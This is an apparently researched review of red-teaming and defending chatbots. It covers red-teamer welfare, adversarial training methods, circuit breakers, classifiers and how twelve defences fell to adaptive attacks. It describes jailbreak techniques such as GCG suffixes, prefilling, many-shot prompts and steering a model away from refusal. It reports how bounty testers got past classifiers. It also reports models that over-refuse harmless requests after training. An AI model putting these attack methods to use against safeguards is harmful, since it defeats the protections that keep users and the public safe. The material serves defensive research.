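Chatbot developers ask red-teamers to look for much worse content than an injury in a story. A red-teamer may have to pose as a racist, a trafficker or someone who abuses children, invent a plan to get help from the model, and then read and grade the answer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes who does this work. Some red-teamers are employees, and others are crowdworkers employed through outside companies, often overseas. More than 2,000 people volunteered at one hacking conference in 2023. Outside experts sometimes receive access to a model or prestige instead of money.

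There is little direct evidence of harm. The main source is an interview study by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from those in the earlier sections. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that the study found red-teamers with poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger, and moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that their own red-teaming had taken "a deep emotional toll". These accounts show that some people suffer, but they don't show how common this is.

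By contrast, crowdworkers in a 2022 study at Anthropic felt positively about their task, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. Ganguli and colleagues had asked several hundred workers to make a chatbot behave badly, and also surveyed their well-being. Both findings can be true. Crowdworkers who choose a task and can leave it may fare better than people who do the work for months. A survey during a project could also miss problems that appear later.

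Most of the remaining argument rests on comparison with other jobs. Some content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from social media, have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some have sued their employers. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Red-teamers see similar material, so they probably face a similar risk, but the amount and type of exposure differ.

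Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming may be worse in one respect, because red-teamers help create the material. They cite research on soldiers who had killed and on slaughterhouse workers, and an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. The participants showed physical signs of stress even when they knew the character wasn't real and communicated with it only by text. The experiment supports the idea that pretend cruelty can be upsetting, but it doesn't show lasting harm, and the comparison between killing and typing to a chatbot is weak.

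Gillespie and colleagues' essay isn't independent support for these claims, because the two papers share a co-author, Jina Suh, and both appear to draw on the interviews by Zhang and colleagues. Gillespie and colleagues also say that there is little research on how red-teaming affects people.

The proposed protections include warnings about the material, regular breaks, a choice of topics and the right to refuse a task. Gillespie and colleagues also stress contact with other red-teamers, since secrecy agreements can stop people from talking to anyone else. Counselling is useful only if workers can take time for it and don't fear for their jobs. Nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 conference, which the organisers took as a good sign, but people may need help and not ask for it. Most of these measures cost little compared with the work, although nobody seems to have tested how well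 they protect red-teamers.

### Automated attackers

A language model can write attacks faster than people can, an approach Perez and colleagues proposed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). In Redwood Research's second round, GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases and people only labelled them. About one in five contained an injury, so each real attack required about five labels. At half a minute per label, that is under three minutes of human work, compared with 13 minutes for an attack written with the tool. But each paraphrase starts from an attack that a person has already found, so this method adds variety of wording more than new ideas.

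Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to find attacks on its own, and failed. Training needs an automatic signal of success, and no program could reliably detect whether a sentence contained an injury, so they rewarded the model when two classifiers disagreed about a sentence. Often the disagreement came from one classifier's false alarm, not from an injury the other had missed. The model also kept producing similar sentences.

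They gave a more general reason for the difficulty. If a program could recognise the classifier's mistakes, the developer could use that program as the classifier. This objection is weaker when the classifier has to be small and fast, because a larger model that would be too slow for daily use can judge the attacks during training, but stronger for a developer's most capable model, which has no better model to check it. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2022, so a current one could probably label most injury snippets well. People would still have to define an injury, settle the unclear cases and check that the model didn't consistently mislabel certain kinds of snippet.

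Programs can now use gradients to search for chatbot jailbreaks, which removes much of the writing people had to do. Deciding what counts as harm is harder to automate because the answer depends on context and changes over time. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that developers will ever automate it fully. They cite Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who drew lessons from red-teaming 100 AI products in 2025 and argued that the work will always need people. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that automation could hide the people who remain and draw money away from their care. If programs handle the easy cases, those people may spend more of their day on the worst material.

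## Adversarial training of language models, 2023 to 2026

Adversarial training of a chatbot uses a program to search for jailbreaks and teaches the model to refuse them, while further training on ordinary conversations keeps it useful. The method is the same as for images, but the search takes far more computation, so most research has looked for a quicker substitute.

### Why attacks on text take longer

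A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token strings.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a string to add to the end of a prompt. At each step it uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, runs the model on several hundred of them and keeps the best. It needs these trial runs because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes well, but a swap is a large one. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack can take hundreds of thousands of passes through the model.

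Each pass also takes more computation. A model with 7 billion weights uses roughly 14 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.4 trillion for a prompt of 100 tokens. That is over a hundred times as many as the smallest Wide ResNet in Debenedetti and colleagues' study uses for an image. If GCG runs for 500 steps with 513 passes each, the search takes more than a million times as much computation as running PGD-10 on an image with that Wide ResNet.

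In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported that finding one attack string for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. Jain and colleagues (2023) had avoided this search by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but the model didn't become robust. In May 2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* still described searching for token attacks during training as often impractical.

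### A pool of attack strings

Mazeika and colleagues borrowed an idea from free training, which carries its changes over from one batch to the next. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack strings, each paired with the harmful answer it should produce. For each update, the program draws eight strings, improves them with five GCG steps against the current weights and returns them to the pool. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. The training loss is:

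```
loss  =  − log( 1 − P(harmful answer | attacked prompt) )
         − log P(refusal | attacked prompt)
         + ordinary loss on harmless conversations
```

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first term is 2.3 when the harmful answer has a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when it has a probability of 10%. The second term rewards a fixed refusal, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything.

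Training Mistral 7B, a base model without chat training, for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Starting each attack from scratch would have meant 4,000 searches of 20 minutes, or about 1,330 GPU-hours. Reusing a pool of attacks saved compute but made the attacks weaker, since each place in the pool got only about 110 search steps over the whole run.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base with much the same code. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the same team published:

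| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a direct request) | about 65% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, which explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 gave excellent protection against GCG, the attack used in training, but very little against PAIR and TAP, which produce readable text. Zephyr was also an easy model to improve, because it answered about two-thirds of harmful requests without any attack. Against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which had only ordinary safety training, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time, but PAIR and TAP succeeded only 9.3% of the time. Llama 2's average attack success rate across all the attacks was lower than R2D2's.

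Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had preserved general performance, because their R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a larger gap with Zephyr, which scored 7.28 compared with 5.74 for R2D2.

### Attacking embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed gradually. An attacker with access to the model's internals can therefore use PGD on embeddings much as on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack take ten gradient steps to move each token's embedding by up to a small distance ε. The result usually matches no real token, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so no user could type it. Training against these attacks is useful only if it also helps the model resist prompts that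 users can type.

Their first version, CAT, uses this loss:

```
loss  =  − log P(refusal | x + δ)
         + log P(harmful answer | x + δ)
         − log P(good answer | harmless prompt)
```

Here x is the embedded prompt and δ is the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. CAT gives the first two terms half the weight of the third, and almost no reward for improving either of them past a cutoff. In early experiments without good cutoffs, models came to refuse harmless requests too.

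The second version, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model on the unaltered prompt:

```
h     =  log( odds of refusal over harm, new model on x + δ )
         − log( the same odds, original model on x )
loss  =  ( h − 1/(2β) )²
```

With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when h equals 2, where the odds have risen by a factor of about 7.4. The loss increases again at higher values of h, so training does not push the model to make refusal overwhelmingly likely.

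At 3.2 seconds per update on one A100, CAPO's 360 updates would take about 19 minutes and CAT's 780 about 42 minutes, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2. Part of the gap probably comes from CAPO and CAT using low-rank adapters and four-bit weights, which reduce the resources needed for training.

The published claim that CAPO needs 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 is less reliable. The calculation uses 2,000 updates with 32 attack strings each for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 500 updates with eight. Correcting the number of updates lowers the ratio to 75, and correcting the number of strings as well lowers it to about 19. The figure of 500 is probably right, because 2,000 updates at the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured would take 871 GPU-hours.

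They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests. The "harmless" column gives the share of harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion weights) | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
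| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% | 6.04 |

Training on impossible prompts transfers unevenly to real ones. CAT lowered PAIR's success rate against Zephyr from 87.5% to 10% but made no difference on Phi-3-Mini. The test used 40 requests, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences are not meaningful. The results table also mislabels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, judging by the listed settings and the discussion, and reports a score of 99%, which is impossible with 40 questions.

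Two checks support the main result. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without attacks, GCG's success rate barely changed, so the improvement came from the attacks. When they removed the limit on δ, the embedding attack broke every model. It might have failed if the training had merely masked the gradients. Their claim that robustness to embedding attacks predicts robustness to GCG has weaker support. The correlation is 0.99, but the reported significance fits a sample of only about four models.

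Training with a single attack step, as in FGSM, lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. The model lost slightly more ability with one step, but the total number of passes would fall to a quarter. Single-step training has led to catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers, so this method needs testing against attacks besides GCG.

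Later researchers have combined the two kinds of attack. *MixAT* adds some real-text attacks to the embedding attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that its running time stays close to that of CAT and CAPO. That paper also cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that the length of attack string a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training strings would roughly quadruple it. If this holds widely, developers can train on short strings, which are quicker to find.

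### Refusing harmless requests

The R2D2 model refused more than half of the harmless requests in the table above, including "Tell me a story". Xhonneux and colleagues had written these requests in the blunt style of HarmBench's harmful ones, and the model seems to have learned to refuse that style. When asked politely, it would tell a story, but it would also explain how to build a bomb, so refusing based on style made it both less useful and less safe. It complied with 12.5% of a set of politely worded harmful requests, according to an automatic grader that missed some harmful answers.

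Standard ability tests can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and the model may refuse only when the template is present. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them. Zephyr with CAT refused 217, which suggests that its near-perfect score on the 40 harmless requests understates how often it refuses harmless questions. Phi-3-Mini refused 20 after CAT and two after CAPO.

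R2D2 doesn't always cause this much over-refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat, which still answered 93.8% of harmless requests, down from 97.6%. GPT-4 wrote these requests, which also resembled harmful ones in style. The starting model probably matters, because Llama 2 7B Chat had already been trained to refuse, while Mistral's base model had to learn refusal and conversation in the same short run.

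### Attacking hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper in the model, to its activations. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so a small change there might stand for many different prompts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hoped that this would protect models from attacks nobody had thought of. Their objective is the usual min-max formula with the change in a new place:

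```
min over θ of  E(x,y) [ max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of  L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]
```

Here f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g is the part after it. An attack step needs to rerun only g, but the best results came from attacking early layers. In Llama 2 7B, the attacked layer was layer 4 of 32, so each step skipped about an eighth of the model.

In one test, which used Redwood Research's injury data, they trained a classifier with latent attacks but no human-written ones, then tested it on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. Latent attacks improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance by only 1.1% more than embedding attacks did. They also measured how well Llama 2 forgot harmful text and backdoors planted in it, but did not test jailbreaks. In some settings, training with either kind of attack made a backdoor harder to remove.

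This attack is untargeted, but Sheshadri and colleagues made a targeted version that pushes the activations towards a particular harmful answer:

```
attack   =  − log P(harmful | δ)  −  log( 1 − P(refusal | δ) )
defence  =  − log P(refusal | δ)  −  log( 1 − P(harmful | δ) )
```

The attack chooses δ to lower the first loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the second. The program attacks four layers at once, each with its own limit, and changes only the activations for the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, an extra loss term penalises drift from the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The researchers combined this with embedding attacks and compared the result with refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without an attack.

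| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many-shot success, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Relative training computation | – | 1 | 9 |

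In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the gain against GCG, with a ninth of the computation. Using latent attacks in training matters more against PAIR, which refusal training alone made more successful. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. People could still find gaps in the hardened model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a question about history.

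On Llama 2, R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, and latent training used 9 times as many. R2D2 therefore used about 730 times as many passes as latent training, but only 36 times as many GPU-hours, probably because GPUs can run GCG's many trial passes in parallel. Every run took less than 12 hours and R2D2 used eight GPUs, so R2D2 took less than 96 GPU-hours and latent training less than about three.

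Training against targeted latent attacks also helped remove backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with planted triggers to prefer harmless answers, without knowing the triggers. In one model, the average safety score of answers to triggered prompts rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary training and to 2.78 with latent attacks. But training with latent attacks doesn't seem to erase knowledge completely. They also used it to make models forget dangerous biology and hacking material, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of that material. This recovered 60% of the lost knowledge on average, compared with 75% when the forgetting had not involved latent attacks.

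### The same model, four success rates

The inventors of each method produced most of these figures themselves, and the measurements differ so much that scores from different studies are not comparable. Llama 2 7B Chat, before any of this extra training, appears in three of the studies:

| Study | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 32.5% | 9.3% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5% | 0% |
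| Sheshadri and colleagues, StrongREJECT grader | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, HarmBench grader | 41.7% | 39.0% |

A grader is a program, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer is harmful. In the last two rows only the grader changes, and GCG's success more than doubles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even the stricter StrongREJECT grader sometimes marks failed attacks as successful. The requests and the effort put into each attack also vary between studies. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable, and they consistently show that R2D2 is no longer the best use of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 was weak against PAIR when they tested the published model.

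### Larger models, and the balance between attack and defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether defenders gain an advantage as models and compute budgets grow. They mainly tested classifiers, because small models can do simple tasks such as spotting spam almost as well as large ones, which makes it fair to compare them. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

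Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models.

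Safety-trained chat models may behave differently. Howe and colleagues found that resistance to GCG improved with each increase in size among Qwen2.5 chat models, and suggested that larger models learn more from safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three sizes of model from the same family and found that the benefit of size depended on the attack.

In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but each example took so much more computation that small models gained more per FLOP. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) reanalyses the spam experiments and measures the training needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. Larger models needed less of this training as a share of the computation used for pretraining, the original training on general text. The two results are compatible. For example, if one model has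 had 100 times as much pretraining as another and needs a third of the share, it still needs about 33 times as much computation for defence, but the defence adds proportionally less to its total computation.

The same paper reports that no model of any size reached the 10% target after training on random strings of tokens. Using a very weak attack to save computation therefore fails for text, as it did for images.

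Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that when the defender doubled their computation, an attacker could maintain the same success rate without doubling theirs. If the slope were 0.5, an attacker would need only 41% more computation for each doubling by the defender, and would gain an advantage if both sides doubled theirs.

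The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights and one main attack. The comparison also omits how often each side has to do its work. A developer trains the model once to protect it against every prompt, while GCG in these experiments has to search again for each one. An attacker who can reuse a string across prompts avoids much of that searching.

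### What developers have disclosed

Sheshadri and colleagues list the technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2 among their examples of adversarial training. They use the term more loosely than it is used for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues describe the safety work on GPT-4 and Llama 2 as fine-tuning on safety data combined with manual red-teaming. Such training teaches a model to resist attacks that someone has already found, and doesn't need a new search at every update. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote in early 2024 that companies relied on manual red-teaming and that filters were the most widely used defence in deployed products. All three reports describe models from 2023, so they are poor evidence of how developers train current models.

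The published experiments don't show whether these methods work on much larger chatbots. Xhonneux and colleagues stopped at 7 billion weights because they lacked the computing power to train larger models, and Sheshadri and colleagues stopped at 8 billion. GPU costs are unlikely to stop a large developer, though. An R2D2 run of 96 GPU-hours would cost about $430 at the H100 price quoted earlier. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same run on a model with 700 billion weights would cost about $43,000, and the latent method would cost about $1,200. A developer would need many more harmful requests than these experiments used, and several runs to find settings that don't make the model refuse ordinary questions.

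## Cheaper safeguards for trained language models

A developer with a finished chatbot can add a safeguard to the model or around it without searching for jailbreaks. Some safeguards take a few minutes of training and add no computation to later queries. Others add computation to every query, as purification does for images, so the total computation grows with use.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if a jailbreak bypasses the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Their method alters the activations that harmful text produces in the model, so that the model breaks off into a refusal or nonsense. It needs no attacks during training, unlike latent adversarial training, which also works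 on activations but has to attack them at every update.

The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers, which a language model without safety training wrote. The other contains text on which the model should stay the same, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The program trains low-rank adapters and compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original:

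```
loss  =  c₁ · max( 0, cos( h(x), h₀(x) ) )  +  c₂ · ‖ h(r) − h₀(r) ‖

c₁  =  α · (1 − t / 2T)          c₂  =  α · t / 2T
```

Here h gives the activations of the model in training, h₀ gives those of the frozen copy, x is a harmful text, and r is a text to preserve. If the original activations for a harmful sentence are (3, 4), turning them to (4, 3) lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.96, while turning them to (4, −3), at right angles to the original, lowers it to 0 and removes the penalty. The distance term keeps the activations for r close to those of the frozen copy. As the update number t goes from 0 to T, c₁ falls from α to α/2 and c₂ rises from 0 to α/2, so training concentrates on disruption at first and gives disruption and preservation equal weight by the end.

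Llama 3 8B already refused most harmful requests, which made harmful activations hard to produce, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the text to preserve, because the model lost some of its general ability without them.

Training took 150 updates of 16 examples each, which ran in 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. CAPO takes about as long, while R2D2 used nearly 400 times as much GPU time. The finished model runs at its normal speed.

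The first five rows below give attack success rates on HarmBench. The refusal rates come from 500 harmless requests that real users sent to a chatbot.

| | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
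| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers did better than R2D2 against every attack compared here except GCG, the attack that R2D2 trains on. The comparison isn't exact, because R2D2 started from Mistral's base model rather than its chat model. Circuit breakers hardly changed conversation scores, but they increased the number of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused from 11 to 31 out of 500.

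The method also helped a chatbot that accepts pictures. A PGD attack on the picture, with a large budget of 32/255, made the original model comply with 91.0% of harmful requests and the modified one with 14.3%. Zou and colleagues point out that circuit breakers can't protect an ordinary image classifier, since no label such as "dog" is harmful. Models trained on text from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, were less robust in categories unlike it.

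### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The developer compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction associated with refusing, and adds a multiple of it to the activations at every token. Zou and colleagues mention activation steering as an earlier way to make models more resistant to attack.

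Steering adds almost no computation. Shifting ten layers of 4,096 activations each takes about 82,000 operations per token, while a model with 8 billion weights uses about 16 billion to process that token. The more likely drawback is that the model becomes less useful. The same shift applies to every prompt, so one strong enough to stop jailbreaks may also make the model refuse harmless requests. The developer has to find a tolerable strength by trial and error.

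Anyone who has a model's weights can also steer it away from refusing, so a developer who publishes the weights gives others that control. In tests by Zou and colleagues, this attack succeeded 91.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 8.7% of the time against the version with circuit breakers.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested circuit breakers and eleven other defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

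| Defence | Approach | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful activations | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tunes the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | above 90% |
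| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The table omits Data Sentinel, which needs a different measure but also failed every time. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But they do show that the original tests were weak evidence of security. In those tests, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and the two defences in the top row let through as few as 1%.

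Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of early image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks. The comparison fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign well, but it fits circuit breakers less well because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text rather than attacks. A more likely explanation is that the original tests, though varied, included no attack designed to get around circuit breakers.

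People were still better attackers than programs. More than 500 people competed online to break some of the defences. On a selection of the cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so their results don't show how much harder a defence makes an attack. A defence that fails every time in such a test may still stop casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues say this of the filters, which they consider useful but limited.

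### Classifiers that read the conversation

Large developers can afford better filters than the small filters in that test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was not among the twelve, Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer first writes a constitution, a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For example, the list allows high-school chemistry but not buying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of harmful and harmless conversations based on the list. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these conversations, and an automated red-teamer adds jailbreaks.

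The developer fine-tunes two language models as classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the chatbot's answer, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In effect, the developer trains the classifiers against attacks instead of retraining the chatbot. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and train new classifiers.

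Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants submitted 113 reports, but in none of them had they got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour.

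One report at first seemed to succeed because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered. Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points.

That prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version for chemical weapons alone, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted topics. It raised the chatbot's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation for each answer. The extra refusals were more common among harmless questions about chemistry. In automated tests, the second version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype,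 which could withstand attack much more easily because it refused almost half of all questions.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much each part of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% with ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and also adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. The rate for the unprotected model is low because many red-teamers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which also made the answers less harmful.

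Partial answers may be of limited use to an attacker. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a similar calculation. It assumes that success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, which is doubtful when the same trick works on similar questions.

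### Reducing the cost of classifiers

A classifier requires extra computation every time someone uses the chatbot. An overhead of 23.7% adds 237 GPU-hours a day to a service that uses 1,000. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this overhead and fixed a weakness that further testing had exposed.

The answer classifier checked answers without the question, so it sometimes missed those that were harmful only in context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange, which raised computation by half. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the main one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier. A newer,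 more efficient main classifier accounts for a factor of 3, so the two-stage design itself cut computation by less than half.

The largest saving came from a linear probe, which reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

```
score at token t     zₜ  =  w · aₜ + b
smoothed score       sₜ  =  average of the last 16 values of z
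weight in training      =  exp(sₜ) / ( sum of exp(s) over all tokens )
```

Here aₜ is the list of activations from every layer at token t, and training sets w and b. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Smoothing stops a single odd token from blocking an answer. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the conversation as it unfolds. Many harmful conversations begin innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give innocent openings high scores. The training weights address this by giving more weight to tokens with higher smoothed scores. If a token in the opening scores −4 and one in the harmful part scores 2, the harmful token gets 99.8% of the weight shared between them, so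 a low score on the opening adds very little to the training loss. In a harmless conversation, the highest-scoring token gets the most weight, so training concentrates on removing false alarms.

Zou and colleagues had already trained a simpler probe on the same text as their circuit breakers. It lowered the average attack success rate against Llama 3 from 32.6% to 9.0%, while circuit breakers lowered it to 3.1% with the same rate of refusals. Their attackers didn't know about the probe, so it would probably do worse against an adaptive attack. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built did nearly as well alone as a fine-tuned classifier. The two made different mistakes, so they worked better together than either alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

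In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and the program combines the two scores. The table gives computation relative to a rebuilt version of the older system. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
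|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt system had the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1%. The service in the example above would then need about 8 extra GPU-hours a day instead of 237.

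The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the two-stage system, testers would find at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, they would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. The test questions, the rewards and the chatbot behind the classifiers also changed between some of the tests.

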